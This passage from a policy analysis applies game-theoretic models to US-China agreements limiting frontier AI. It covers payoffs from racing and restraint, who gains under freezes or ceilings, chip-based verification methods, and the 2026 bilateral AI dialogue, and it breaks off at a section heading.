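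The danger of a race between two states does not by itself remove the temptation to cheat, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs show. They start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state gets 3 from joint restraint, 4 from racing alone, 2 from joint racing and 0 from restraint alone. Adding the dangers of a race lowers joint racing to 1, but a state can still get 4 by racing alone. They then lower racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing now ties with restraint if the rival shows restraint and is still better if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will show restraint favours racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that racing provokes rivals to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

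Some of the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe would clearly apply to a state that cheated alone. Its rival might attack if it discovered the project, and success would still concentrate power at home. The risk of losing control of the AI is harder to judge. A state whose rival has paused faces less competition and could take more care, which fits Gan's assumption that one state advancing is half as dangerous as two. But the cheating state also has to finish before anyone finds out and cannot ask outside experts to check its work.

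A state in a trust dilemma can also need a lot of confidence that the other will restrain itself. Katzke and Futerman's example uses payoffs of 10 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing. If the payoff is 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone, a state should restrain itself when it is at least 11% sure that the other will. In the 36% column above, it must be about 85% sure. Katzke and Futerman expect the required confidence to fall as joint restraint becomes more valuable compared with joint racing, but it also depends on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff rose from 2 to 9.5 in their example, the required confidence would rise from 11% to 67%.

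They also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the American government considers losing control and Chinese development equally bad, it will build. Restraint would become the better choice only if verification brought the chance of Chinese development below 10%.

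Greater danger can weaken an agreement by making retaliation less believable. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with the simulated ones, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race has fallen enough for the threat to work, and the pause can be sustained from then until month 10.4.

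### How much danger, and how fast a response

Other recent models vary in how they treat the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This multiple is similar to the weight on a rival's points in the earlier illustration of Snidal's argument. A state that pauses alone always loses security by this measure, so both states race and neglect safety. The measure contains no penalty for catastrophe, so nothing in it offsets a state's fear of falling behind.

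Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add that penalty and ask how large it must be. Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses moves more slowly and takes no risk of losing control, but it can still reach superintelligence first. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states. The model measures this harm relative to a safe victory, which is worth 1.

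Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that two evenly matched states will both race if the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, assuming that the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

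Unequal states can behave differently. Suppose the state ahead would win an even contest 88% of the time, and losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader then pauses and the follower races, whatever the other does. The model has no inspections and only one round, so it cannot show whether monitoring would stop the follower from racing. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as seriously harmful, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests the direction of change, but not where any government stands between 1.6 and 8.9.

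Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, combine danger with the speed of detection. Their report concerns AI chips that can prove how their owners have used them. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and treat both defeat and catastrophe as worth 0. An agreement is stable if

**value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first cheat's chance of winning < 1.**

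If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance near 50%, because the other state can join the race almost at once. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%, and detection must be much faster. If winning is worth three times as much, the threshold is 37%, so even immediate detection would not deter cheating between equally matched states. But if winning is worth twice as much and the chance of catastrophe is above 50%, no head start makes cheating worthwhile.

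In this model, either quick detection or a greater chance of catastrophe can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a trust dilemma. A state that doubts the danger therefore needs better monitoring than one that fears losing control. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than to an uncontrolled AI. Accounting for this preference would make cheating somewhat more tempting, because the cheat would have less to fear from losing the race.

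The same calculation applies to joining an agreement. A state that expects an 80% chance of winning an open race would refuse a pause if it valued victory at 1.5 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. It would accept if it put that chance above about 17%, or if the weaker state offered enough in return.

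## Who would gain if every state obeyed an AI limit?

Even if every state that signed an AI limit kept to it, a state might still refuse to sign, because different limits favour different sides. Suppose a leader's AI scores 100 on an imaginary capability scale and a follower's scores 80. Without a limit, the leader adds 20 points a year. The follower adds 28 if it is catching up, 20 if it is keeping pace and 12 if it is falling behind. The table shows the leader's lead after two years.

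| Limit | Follower catching up | Follower keeping pace | Follower falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| Freeze at today's levels | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both at half speed | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| Common ceiling of 110 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Under the ceiling, the leader loses ground in every column, because it reaches 110 in six months and then has to wait while the follower climbs. Under a freeze, a follower that was catching up loses 16 points of ground by signing, while one that was falling behind gains 16. Slowing both sides to half speed has the same effects in a weaker form. It also makes a lead last longer, so a follower that would have drawn level in two and a half years needs five.

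Governments may also disagree about which column describes them. If the leader expects the follower to fall behind, and the follower expects to catch up, each thinks it would lose 16 points under a freeze. Both might refuse even if each trusts the other to comply. Lieshout's advice to compare an agreement with what would happen without it doesn't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about what would happen without it.

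### What the limit covers

Negotiators would have to limit something they can define, and what they choose to limit affects who gains. Aarne and Petrie compare several ways to keep AI from upsetting the balance of power. Capping the size of training runs stops a state from pulling ahead through larger runs, but better algorithms still make it possible to train more capable AI within the cap. A state with more chips can use more AI systems to search for those algorithms, so its lead may widen even if every state has the same cap.

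A cap on each country's total computing power weakens that effect but takes the most from the state with the most computing power. If the leader has 5 million chips and the follower has 1 million, a cap of 1 million each erases the leader's advantage, while capping each country at its current number preserves the five-to-one ratio. A limit on how capable models can be would still leave some inequality, because a leader with five times the chips could run five times as many copies of an equally capable model.

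Aarne and Petrie also consider sharing access to the best models, letting each side veto new kinds of training, and moving all frontier work into a joint project. These arrangements mostly help the follower. Even if the follower never used its veto, the leader could have to slow down or share technology to avoid one.

A state that leads in AI and a state that follows would probably want different promises. The leader would much rather promise not to build anything that threatens other states, such as a defence against their nuclear missiles, and keep the rest of its progress. The follower has reason to demand a limit on the gap between them, and to do so early, because by the time it learns what unforeseen weapons the leader could build, it may be too far behind to bargain.

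Shared safety rules can look neutral but affect one side first. Suppose every model above 105 must go through six months of tests. The leader reaches 105 after three months and stops for the tests. During that pause, a follower that has been improving at the same rate narrows the lead from 20 points to 10. The lead returns to 20 after the follower reaches 105 and goes through its own six months of tests.

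Sharing safety research can help the leader even though it gives the follower something. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses alone for 12 months and both countries eventually complete their programmes. The chance of catastrophe is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. Gan assumes that safety research doesn't speed up capability research, but if a technique that makes models safer also makes them more useful to an army, sharing it narrows the lead.

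An agreement to warn each other of large training runs should change the balance between rival states least, provided the notice gives only a date and a size. Each side is less likely to be surprised, and neither has to slow down. A notice that described training methods would help the trailing state more than the leader, since the trailing state has more to copy.

### When the limit ends

A freeze can preserve the leader's advantage in capability but reduce the time a follower needs to catch up, because computing power keeps growing during the freeze. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 1.2 months after a two-year pause, compared with 4.4 months at the start of the pause. The leader would also resume development, so it could stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if it took two months longer than the follower to restart.

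The balance after a freeze also depends on how many chips each side acquired during it. If the leader is 20 points ahead and has enough chips to add 60 points a year, while the follower has enough to add 30, the lead grows to 50 points after a year. If the follower has caught up in chips, the lead stays at 20. Aarne and Petrie call the unused capacity a "compute overhang" and warn that an extremely rapid race could follow if an agreement collapsed.

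A freeze on models would shift competition to chips and data centres unless the agreement also limited those. A leading state whose main advantage is in chips would have to consider how much of that advantage would remain when the freeze ended.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The AI Futures Project judges that a follower is four to eight months behind the leader, which is the most specific recent figure for models. Gan, writing in November 2026, applies it to a generic leader and follower and does not present it as an estimate of national capabilities. Small differences in the lag also imply large differences in how much a follower depends on the leader. If catching up takes 12 months in either case, about 94% of the progress of a follower four months behind comes from knowledge spreading from the leader, compared with 58% for a follower eight months behind.

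The gap in chips is probably longer, but the evidence is no firmer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can obtain under an American licence. It quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November 2026 that Chinese firms, which were building their own chips, were "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending export controls in a television interview and gave no measurement.

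The United States would have different reasons to object to a freeze on models and to an equal cap on chips. A freeze would preserve its lead of some months in models, but would stop American companies from using their larger advantage in chips to extend that lead. An equal cap would remove the advantage in chips.

### Objections that certain compliance would remove

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make an unusually direct case against AI limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026 by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They give two reasons why China would favour such limits. They write that "Beijing intends to cheat", because American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China. They add that China is behind in advanced models and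 hardware, so it benefits from slowing everyone else. The institute's journal also published a lightly revised version, which is not an independent source.

If every state were certain to comply, their claims that China would cheat and that verification is almost impossible would no longer apply. Their evidence for the first claim is mostly historical, from China's conduct in trade agreements and from German and Soviet treaty violations. They also say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Better detection would not have solved that problem.

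Dodge and Hochberg's argument about China, the state that is behind, is harder to classify. They describe China's advantage as "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up". Speeding up under a treaty that required both sides to slow down would be cheating, so this version of the objection would also disappear if every state obeyed. But China could still gain from a treaty that everyone obeyed. A ceiling would let it catch up legally, and a freeze would help it if it would otherwise have fallen further behind. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to cut off China's access to chips, tools and talent, which they expect to hold China back. If they are right, even a freeze that both sides obeyed would keep the United States from widening its lead.

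How long that lead could grow is uncertain. They cite estimates that America's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, 29% to 50% of the advantage would disappear during a five-year pause. The half-life figure needs independent support because it comes from a section that they say was largely written by the AI model Claude and then edited by them.

Dodge and Hochberg recommend going as quickly as possible to keep "technical overmatch" and want Washington to gain an asymmetric advantage, which is more than protection against falling behind. Grieco's defensive states might accept a freeze that every state obeyed and that preserved their position, but a government that wanted superiority would refuse it. That refusal is closer to Deadlock than to fear of unequal gains.

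### What the two governments say

American officials also talk mostly about keeping the lead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes a CNBC interview in which the Treasury secretary said, "We must stay ahead", and called continued work at the frontier the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. It also quotes President Donald Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". Even if every state complied, a limit that let China draw level would not address the concern in either statement.

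Trump also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A rule could do that even if China obeyed it and gained nothing, so this objection concerns neither cheating nor relative gains. None of these remarks cites Chinese cheating as the reason for refusing a limit. They are weak evidence of private motives, though, because a president seeking good relations with his Chinese counterpart may avoid accusing him of cheating.

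Chinese officials speak more often about cooperation. Xi Jinping urged the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China also wants wider access to the technology. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose membership soon grew from 29 states to 37. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes the organisation's aim as preventing Western companies from monopolising AI.

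Dodge and Hochberg see this organisation as a way to spread technology to China while regulation slows the United States. China's position is also what one would expect from a country that is behind, whether or not it intends to comply. If it agreed to a freeze while American chip controls stayed in place, it would be accepting second place. Even with a perfect guarantee against cheating, China would still demand access and the United States would still demand to stay ahead.

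Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more favourable case for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators. Evaluators need not slow companies down, but coordinating their pace might. Gan cites Amodei for the objection that a government which restrains its own companies may lose its lead to a foreign programme. If only the leader in the opening example slowed to half speed, a follower adding 20 points a year would draw level in two years. Global cooperation would resolve this objection only if the other country slowed down too.

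### The US–China dialogue

The measures the United States and China have agreed on so far do not restrict their AI race. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

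Trump and Xi also agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

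By the time the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Washington had tightened its chip controls, including limits on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Trump said the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. The two governments set November 27 for the next round of the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

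Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this, and TechRadar found no public explanation of how anyone would monitor it. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That may be too simple, because keeping a human in each decision would put whichever side gains more from speed at a greater disadvantage. It is unclear which side that is. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who says that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, but the Pentagon is also expanding its own autonomous forces.

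The dialogue is poor evidence that the two governments could agree on a ceiling or a freeze. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods barely affect who is ahead, so governments worried about relative gains could accept both. So could governments that expected each other to cheat on a more ambitious agreement.

### Models that keep the balance fixed

Some models of AI agreements rule out relative gains by assumption. In Gan's model, a pause keeps the capability gap constant, and each state gets the same share of control over the future whether both pause or both race. That share is half in the main example. Gan also tries unequal shares, such as 60% for the leader, but compliance doesn't change those either. Because the shares are inputs, the model can't show whether a pause would change them.

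A shift of ten percentage points in control is enough to defeat the pause in Gan's example, even though neither state minds the other's gain. Suppose the states would still split control equally in a race, but the pause leaves one of them with 40%. That state's payoff from the pause falls from 2.5 to 2.14, still far above the 1.0 it gets from racing, but it now has less to lose by cheating. Deterring it takes a 48% chance of timely detection instead of 32%. At the original monitoring cost, the most monitoring it would pay for gives only about a 40% chance over 12 months, so the pause fails from the start.

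Aarne and Petrie similarly assume that cooperation preserves the rough balance of power. They acknowledge that this describes a "very equal agreement" and suggest that a follower could offer concessions to a reluctant leader. They also call guaranteeing the balance "a big ask" because a leader would have to give up or share a very significant advantage.

If the agreement weakens the leader's relative position, and is worth only 0.8 to it instead of 1, the leader is less willing to join. In the earlier example, where the leader has an 80% chance of winning an open race, it now joins only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 33%, up from 17%. It is also harder to deter from cheating after it joins. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, it complies only if cheating first would give it less than a 59% chance of winning, compared with 74% before.

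### Does a shared catastrophe outweigh the gap?

Both models also suggest a reply to the relative-gains objection. If an unrestrained race could destroy both states, the benefit of avoiding it may be so large that neither should care who gains a little more. Grieco's formula can test this reply. Suppose each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Apart from avoiding that loss, the leader loses 10 under an AI limit and the follower gains 10. The table shows how sensitive the leader can be to the gap in gains before it refuses the limit.

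| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Highest k at which the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 points | 10 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 5 points | 40 | 60 | 2 |
| 10 points | 90 | 110 | 4.5 |

The gap is 20 in every row because avoiding a catastrophe helps both states equally. A large cut in the risk doesn't remove the inequality, but the leading state benefits enough to accept it. So the reply works if governments believe that the danger is serious and that the limit would reduce it. Trump's statements about the danger are mixed. VOA quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", while KJZZ reports him saying that it may be "too super".

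Even governments that accept the reply could disagree about the terms. A ceiling and a freeze might prevent the same catastrophe. If so, the danger gives both sides a reason to sign an agreement but no reason to prefer one limit to the other. The leader can still hold out for a freeze and the follower for a ceiling.

Powell's condition on the cost of force is another test. In the earlier example, two states each held half of a prize worth 100, and attacking was worthwhile only if the attacker would gain more than it lost in the war. If each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, neither would attack even if it were certain to win the whole prize. An unequal gain from an AI limit would then pose no military threat, so the leading state could ignore it.

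This changes if AI lets one state disable the other's nuclear forces. Suppose that state then has a 90% chance of winning a war and would suffer losses of only 10. It expects 80 from attacking, which is 30 more than it holds. Its victim, which still suffers losses of 100, can expect to end up 140 worse off. A limit that was sure to leave the leader in the victim's position would be worth signing only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 15 percentage points.

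A common ceiling would not put the leader in that position while it lasted, because both states would stop at the same level. The danger would come from military technology the ceiling didn't cover, or from what happened after the ceiling ended. A race without a limit carries the same danger. If the race ends with one state able to disarm the other, the winner gains 30 and the loser loses 140. Leaving catastrophe aside, a leader would prefer a ceiling that left it 10 worse off if its chance of losing the race were above about 24%. If the ceiling also cut the chance of catastrophe by more than four percentage points, the leader would prefer the ceiling even if it were certain to win the race.

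## What would better AI verification do for each obstacle?

Even if a limit on AI suits both governments, it has to apply to something inspectors can check. Most proposals would limit computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that training frontier systems takes huge amounts of it and that development on this scale is detectable. An agreement could set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to account for everything above that threshold. They would mostly track specialised AI chips, but it is still unclear whether a state could break a limit with consumer graphics chips.

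### Four ways to check

Each method in the table would catch a different breach. No AI agreement uses any of them yet, so the speeds are inferred from how each one works.

| Method | Breach it could reveal | Likely speed | Maturity in 2026 | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and tracking chips | Chips moved to a secret site | At the next visit, or sooner with cameras | Inspectors could start now; remote location checks need more secure chips | Sites, chip numbers, spare capacity |
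| Inspecting data centres | Declared chips doing forbidden training | During the run, if sensors work continuously | Researchers are still testing ways to tell one kind of work from another | Network layout, work patterns, bottlenecks |
| Replaying training records | A run that differs from the one declared | After each audit | Developers can keep the records; a trusted place to replay them is missing | Code, data and the model itself |
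| Chips that attest to their use | A forbidden computation | Almost at once | Commercial versions exist but need more work to resist a hostile state | Little, if the hardware is sound |

Chip counts need the least new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. It recommends tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centres, which are hard to find and could split a training run between them. A chip could also report roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a fast reply proves that it is near the server. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could make it seem to be somewhere else.

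Counting chips does not show what they are doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much a verifier could learn from a cluster's electricity use. Even with power readings and a check on the numerical precision of the declared work, some work could stay hidden. The verifier can reduce that amount by re-running the declared work on its own hardware to measure how much energy it should take. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could expose a state that was disguising its activity. They prefer to restrict the cables that connect groups of chips to the outside. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow external one, fast enough to deliver a finished model's answers but too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code.

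Training records allow a closer check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer would save snapshots of a model during training and record which data it used between them. The verifier loads a snapshot, repeats the next segment of training on the same data and checks that the result matches the next snapshot. If 5% of the segments in a record are false, repeating 60 of them at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But repeating a segment requires the developer's code, data and model, so both governments would need a computing cluster they trusted with each other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

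Two designs from June 2026 try to reduce the need for that trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps a cluster's network cables and records the traffic for later checks. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, aims for equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. This second design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both designs would monitor declared clusters, and a tap cannot record traffic in a cluster that inspectors don't know about.

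The most ambitious method puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor would confirm that the chip had done only permitted work, without revealing what that work was. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged in April 2026 that such attestation still needed research before it could withstand serious attacks.

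Each government would also have to believe that the other had not built a back door into the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also propose thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. These tests would have a 63% chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices were compromised, but only about a 10% chance if 100 were. A state might need to compromise only one device to smuggle out a powerful model.

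### Would detection come in time?

In Gan's example, the leader had 12 months to catch a secret programme when the pause began, but only about seven by month 18. Suppose inspectors count chips every six months, and the governments then spend two months arguing over whether any are missing. A breach could go unanswered for eight months, which is within the limit at the start of the pause but too long by month 18. Continuous monitoring would eliminate most of the six-month wait between counts, but it wouldn't shorten the two months of argument.

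Politics can make that second delay much longer. Uppsala University (2026) warns that states have tended not to demand special inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. In a US-China agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power, and each government would have many other interests to weigh before accusing the other. Uppsala University recommends that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

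Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that its unexplained chip time is too small for a violation, so inspectors do not have to account for every hour of every chip's work. A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The table shows how long the site would take to complete a forbidden run of 20 million chip-hours using only its unexplained time.

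| Share of chip time explained | Unexplained chip-hours a month | Months needed for the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 million | 2.8 |
| 95% | 3.6 million | 5.6 |
| 99% | 0.72 million | 27.8 |

Going from 95% to 99% gives inspectors five times as much time. But ten such sites working together at 99% would need only 2.8 months, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country.

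They also have to notice the run before it ends. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a system detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it reveals the violation too late to serve as a warning. By then, the other side can no longer stop the developer from creating the model and may not know where all the copies are.

Undeclared chips are the hardest to cover because they do not appear in any accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore have the United States and China each run its own verification effort alongside a joint technical body. Each country would use satellites and intercepted signals, and the draft borrows the ABM Treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's surveillance. Whistleblowers are another source of evidence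 under the draft, since they might report a secret programme that no sensor could find.

### How a limit can fail without a breach

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train an equally capable system. If they halve it, the site with 95% of its chip time accounted for could secretly train the same system in 2.8 months instead of 5.6.

They can also defeat the limit legally. Suppose an agreement bans training runs on more than 40,000 chips, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. After three years, a state could use 40,000 chips to get a result that would have taken 320,000 when it signed. Inspectors would correctly find that it had complied. Daley adds that a developer can sometimes make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which requires no new training run.

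Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and Aarne and Petrie recommend that they monitor and renegotiate it. In the example, the limit would have to fall from 40,000 chips to 5,000 to keep the same systems out of reach. Many more data centres would then have enough chips to exceed it, so inspectors would need access to more sites, including some that do ordinary commercial work. The leader and the follower could also argue again over who loses more each time the limit is revised.

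Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes restricting algorithms and data as well as computing power, so that progress in one does not cancel the limit on another. This would close the gap if it worked, but inspectors have no way to track ideas that is comparable to counting chips, since a new training method can exist in a few researchers' notes.

### Monitoring or automatic enforcement?

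Monitoring lets a government detect that its partner has broken the rules or left the agreement, but does not prevent either. Aarne and Petrie considered whether AI chips should enforce the rules themselves. Under their proposal, chips would run only permitted computations, and the rules could change only if every government in a set group signed the update. A government could not leave the agreement overnight, because its existing chips would stay restricted. It would first have to produce unrestricted chips, which would take time and give its partners a chance to react.

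If a few hours of forbidden computing were enough to win, detecting the breach as it happened would not help. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement based only on verification would then be unstable, but in April 2025 they did not find such a rapid victory plausible.

If a breach takes longer to pay off, they expect monitoring alone to be more stable, because a government that sees its partner cheat can resume its own work at once. Under automatic enforcement, a state that had secretly found a way around the locks could race ahead while its partner was still trying to unlock its chips. In the earlier example, an agreement held if the first state to cheat had less than a 74% chance of winning. Suppose a prompt response keeps that chance at 60%, while months of locked chips raise it to 80%. Monitoring alone would then deter cheating, but an agreement with automatic enforcement would fail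 once a state had found a way around the locks.

In the worst case, a state would remove the limits on its own chips and then refuse to sign the update that would lift everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this possibility could make automatic enforcement unacceptable to major powers. They suggest that updates expire after a few months, and that a majority could extend an old update if governments disagreed about a new one. An extension would keep the chips running, but the old rules would still bind the states that had been cheated.

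Automatic rules are also hard to write, because a chip would have to detect danger from the computation alone, and much of the harm depends on what someone later does with the result. As a compromise, chips could block a few kinds of training outright and inspectors could judge the rest. Even this would be some way off, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype for letting several governments jointly authorise training runs. Engineers would still have to decide who held the keys and what happened if one government failed to answer a request.

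### Using verification to rebalance an agreement

None of these methods changes who gains from a limit that everyone obeys. They could, however, help governments design terms that both would accept.

One use of better verification is to measure the gap between rivals. Suppose the leading country has 5 million AI chips and believes its rival has between 1 and 3 million. A freeze might preserve a lead of five to one or of less than two to one, and a cautious government would plan for the smaller lead. With a verified count, it would know the size of the lead before signing. The count would not show whose stock would have grown faster without the agreement, so the two governments could accept the same figures and still disagree about who gave up more.

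Measuring AI capability is much harder than counting chips. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) observe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that nobody has a comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Secure hardware could prove that the model being tested is the one its owner uses. But Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is too young to establish many of the models' important properties. Governments could therefore agree on how many chips each has without agreeing on whose AI is more capable.

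Verification could also make an unequal ratio or an adjustable limit credible. In the Washington Naval Treaty, rivals accepted fixed ratios in weapons they could count. For AI, Aarne and Petrie think tracking the chip supply would be enough to verify a cap on each country's total data-centre computing, without special hardware in the chips. An agreement could then let the follower add one chip for every five the leader added, or could raise the follower's allowance if the leader exceeded a forecast.

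Small errors would matter a lot under such a ratio. If inspectors missed 10% of the leader's 5 million chips, the uncounted 500,000 would equal half the stock of a follower with 1 million. The follower would therefore have reason to demand closer inspection of the leader than it accepted for itself. Inspectors can confirm that a ratio holds, but the two governments would still have to bargain over what it should be.

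A third use of verification is to check that the leader shares the benefits it has promised. Some gains are hard to transfer to a partner, but Aarne and Petrie describe a way to share access to an AI model. The leader would place its model on the follower's chips, where secure hardware would keep the follower from copying the model or removing its safeguards. The follower could use the model in private, and the leader could not take it back.

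This would be more reliable compensation than a yearly transfer that the leader could stop once it was stronger. But it would cover only the models already shared, and the follower would still depend on the leader for the next one. Chips could in principle block a new model until its owner had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party, and that governments would more likely enforce sharing by other means.

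Powell's model suggests a fourth use, which is to reduce what the leader could do with its gains. If the leader could prove that it was not building anything that threatened its rival's nuclear forces, the rival would have less reason to fear its progress. The rival could use its own satellites to watch for a large missile defence, as each superpower did under the ABM Treaty. To rule out weapons that nobody has thought of yet, inspectors would have to monitor the leader's whole research system, which Aarne and Petrie concede would be intrusive and very challenging.

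The evidence for these uses is uneven. The naval ratios lasted for more than a decade, but no rival governments have yet tried shared models or proofs of peaceful research.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This ought to be one of the easier bargains to reach, because neither country would have to slow down and both would benefit from fewer surprises.

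He expects the first problem to be what monitoring reveals about other activities. The same computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A government that receives regular reports on the cluster could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out how quickly its rival could mobilise computing power. It could also reanalyse the data years later with better AI, so the inspected government has to consider what the records it hands over today might eventually reveal.

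If that government responds by providing less data, the other side becomes less sure that the government is complying. Officials or legislators who dislike the agreement can then call it unverifiable and demand stricter verification. This requires more access, which renews the fear of espionage.

Daley bases the political step on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban stressed how much a cheater might hide this way, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity unnoticed. Both sides had technical evidence, but it could not settle how much risk to accept. Daley expects similar disputes over what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon.

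He describes which way each side reacts but not how strongly, and the strength determines whether the process settles. Suppose one government asks for ten more kinds of data, its rival responds by withholding five others, and the first government asks for five replacements. If the rival keeps withholding half as many kinds as were last requested, the requests soon become negligible. If it withholds twelve for every ten requested, they keep growing. The INF talks show that governments can escape such a cycle, since the negotiators reached agreement after narrowing their demands for inspection.

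Daley also limits the argument to governments that already want some agreement. A state that is unsure whether its lead will last has reason to exchange warnings, because it might be the one surprised next time. A state that expects a large and durable lead has little reason to join, even if the monitoring is perfect and exposes no secrets, because warning its rival would weaken its advantage. Measuring the balance could make this worse, since a leader that learned it was far ahead might conclude that it could win. If it learned that the race was close, it might be more willing to sign.

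### Can inspectors learn less and still be sure?

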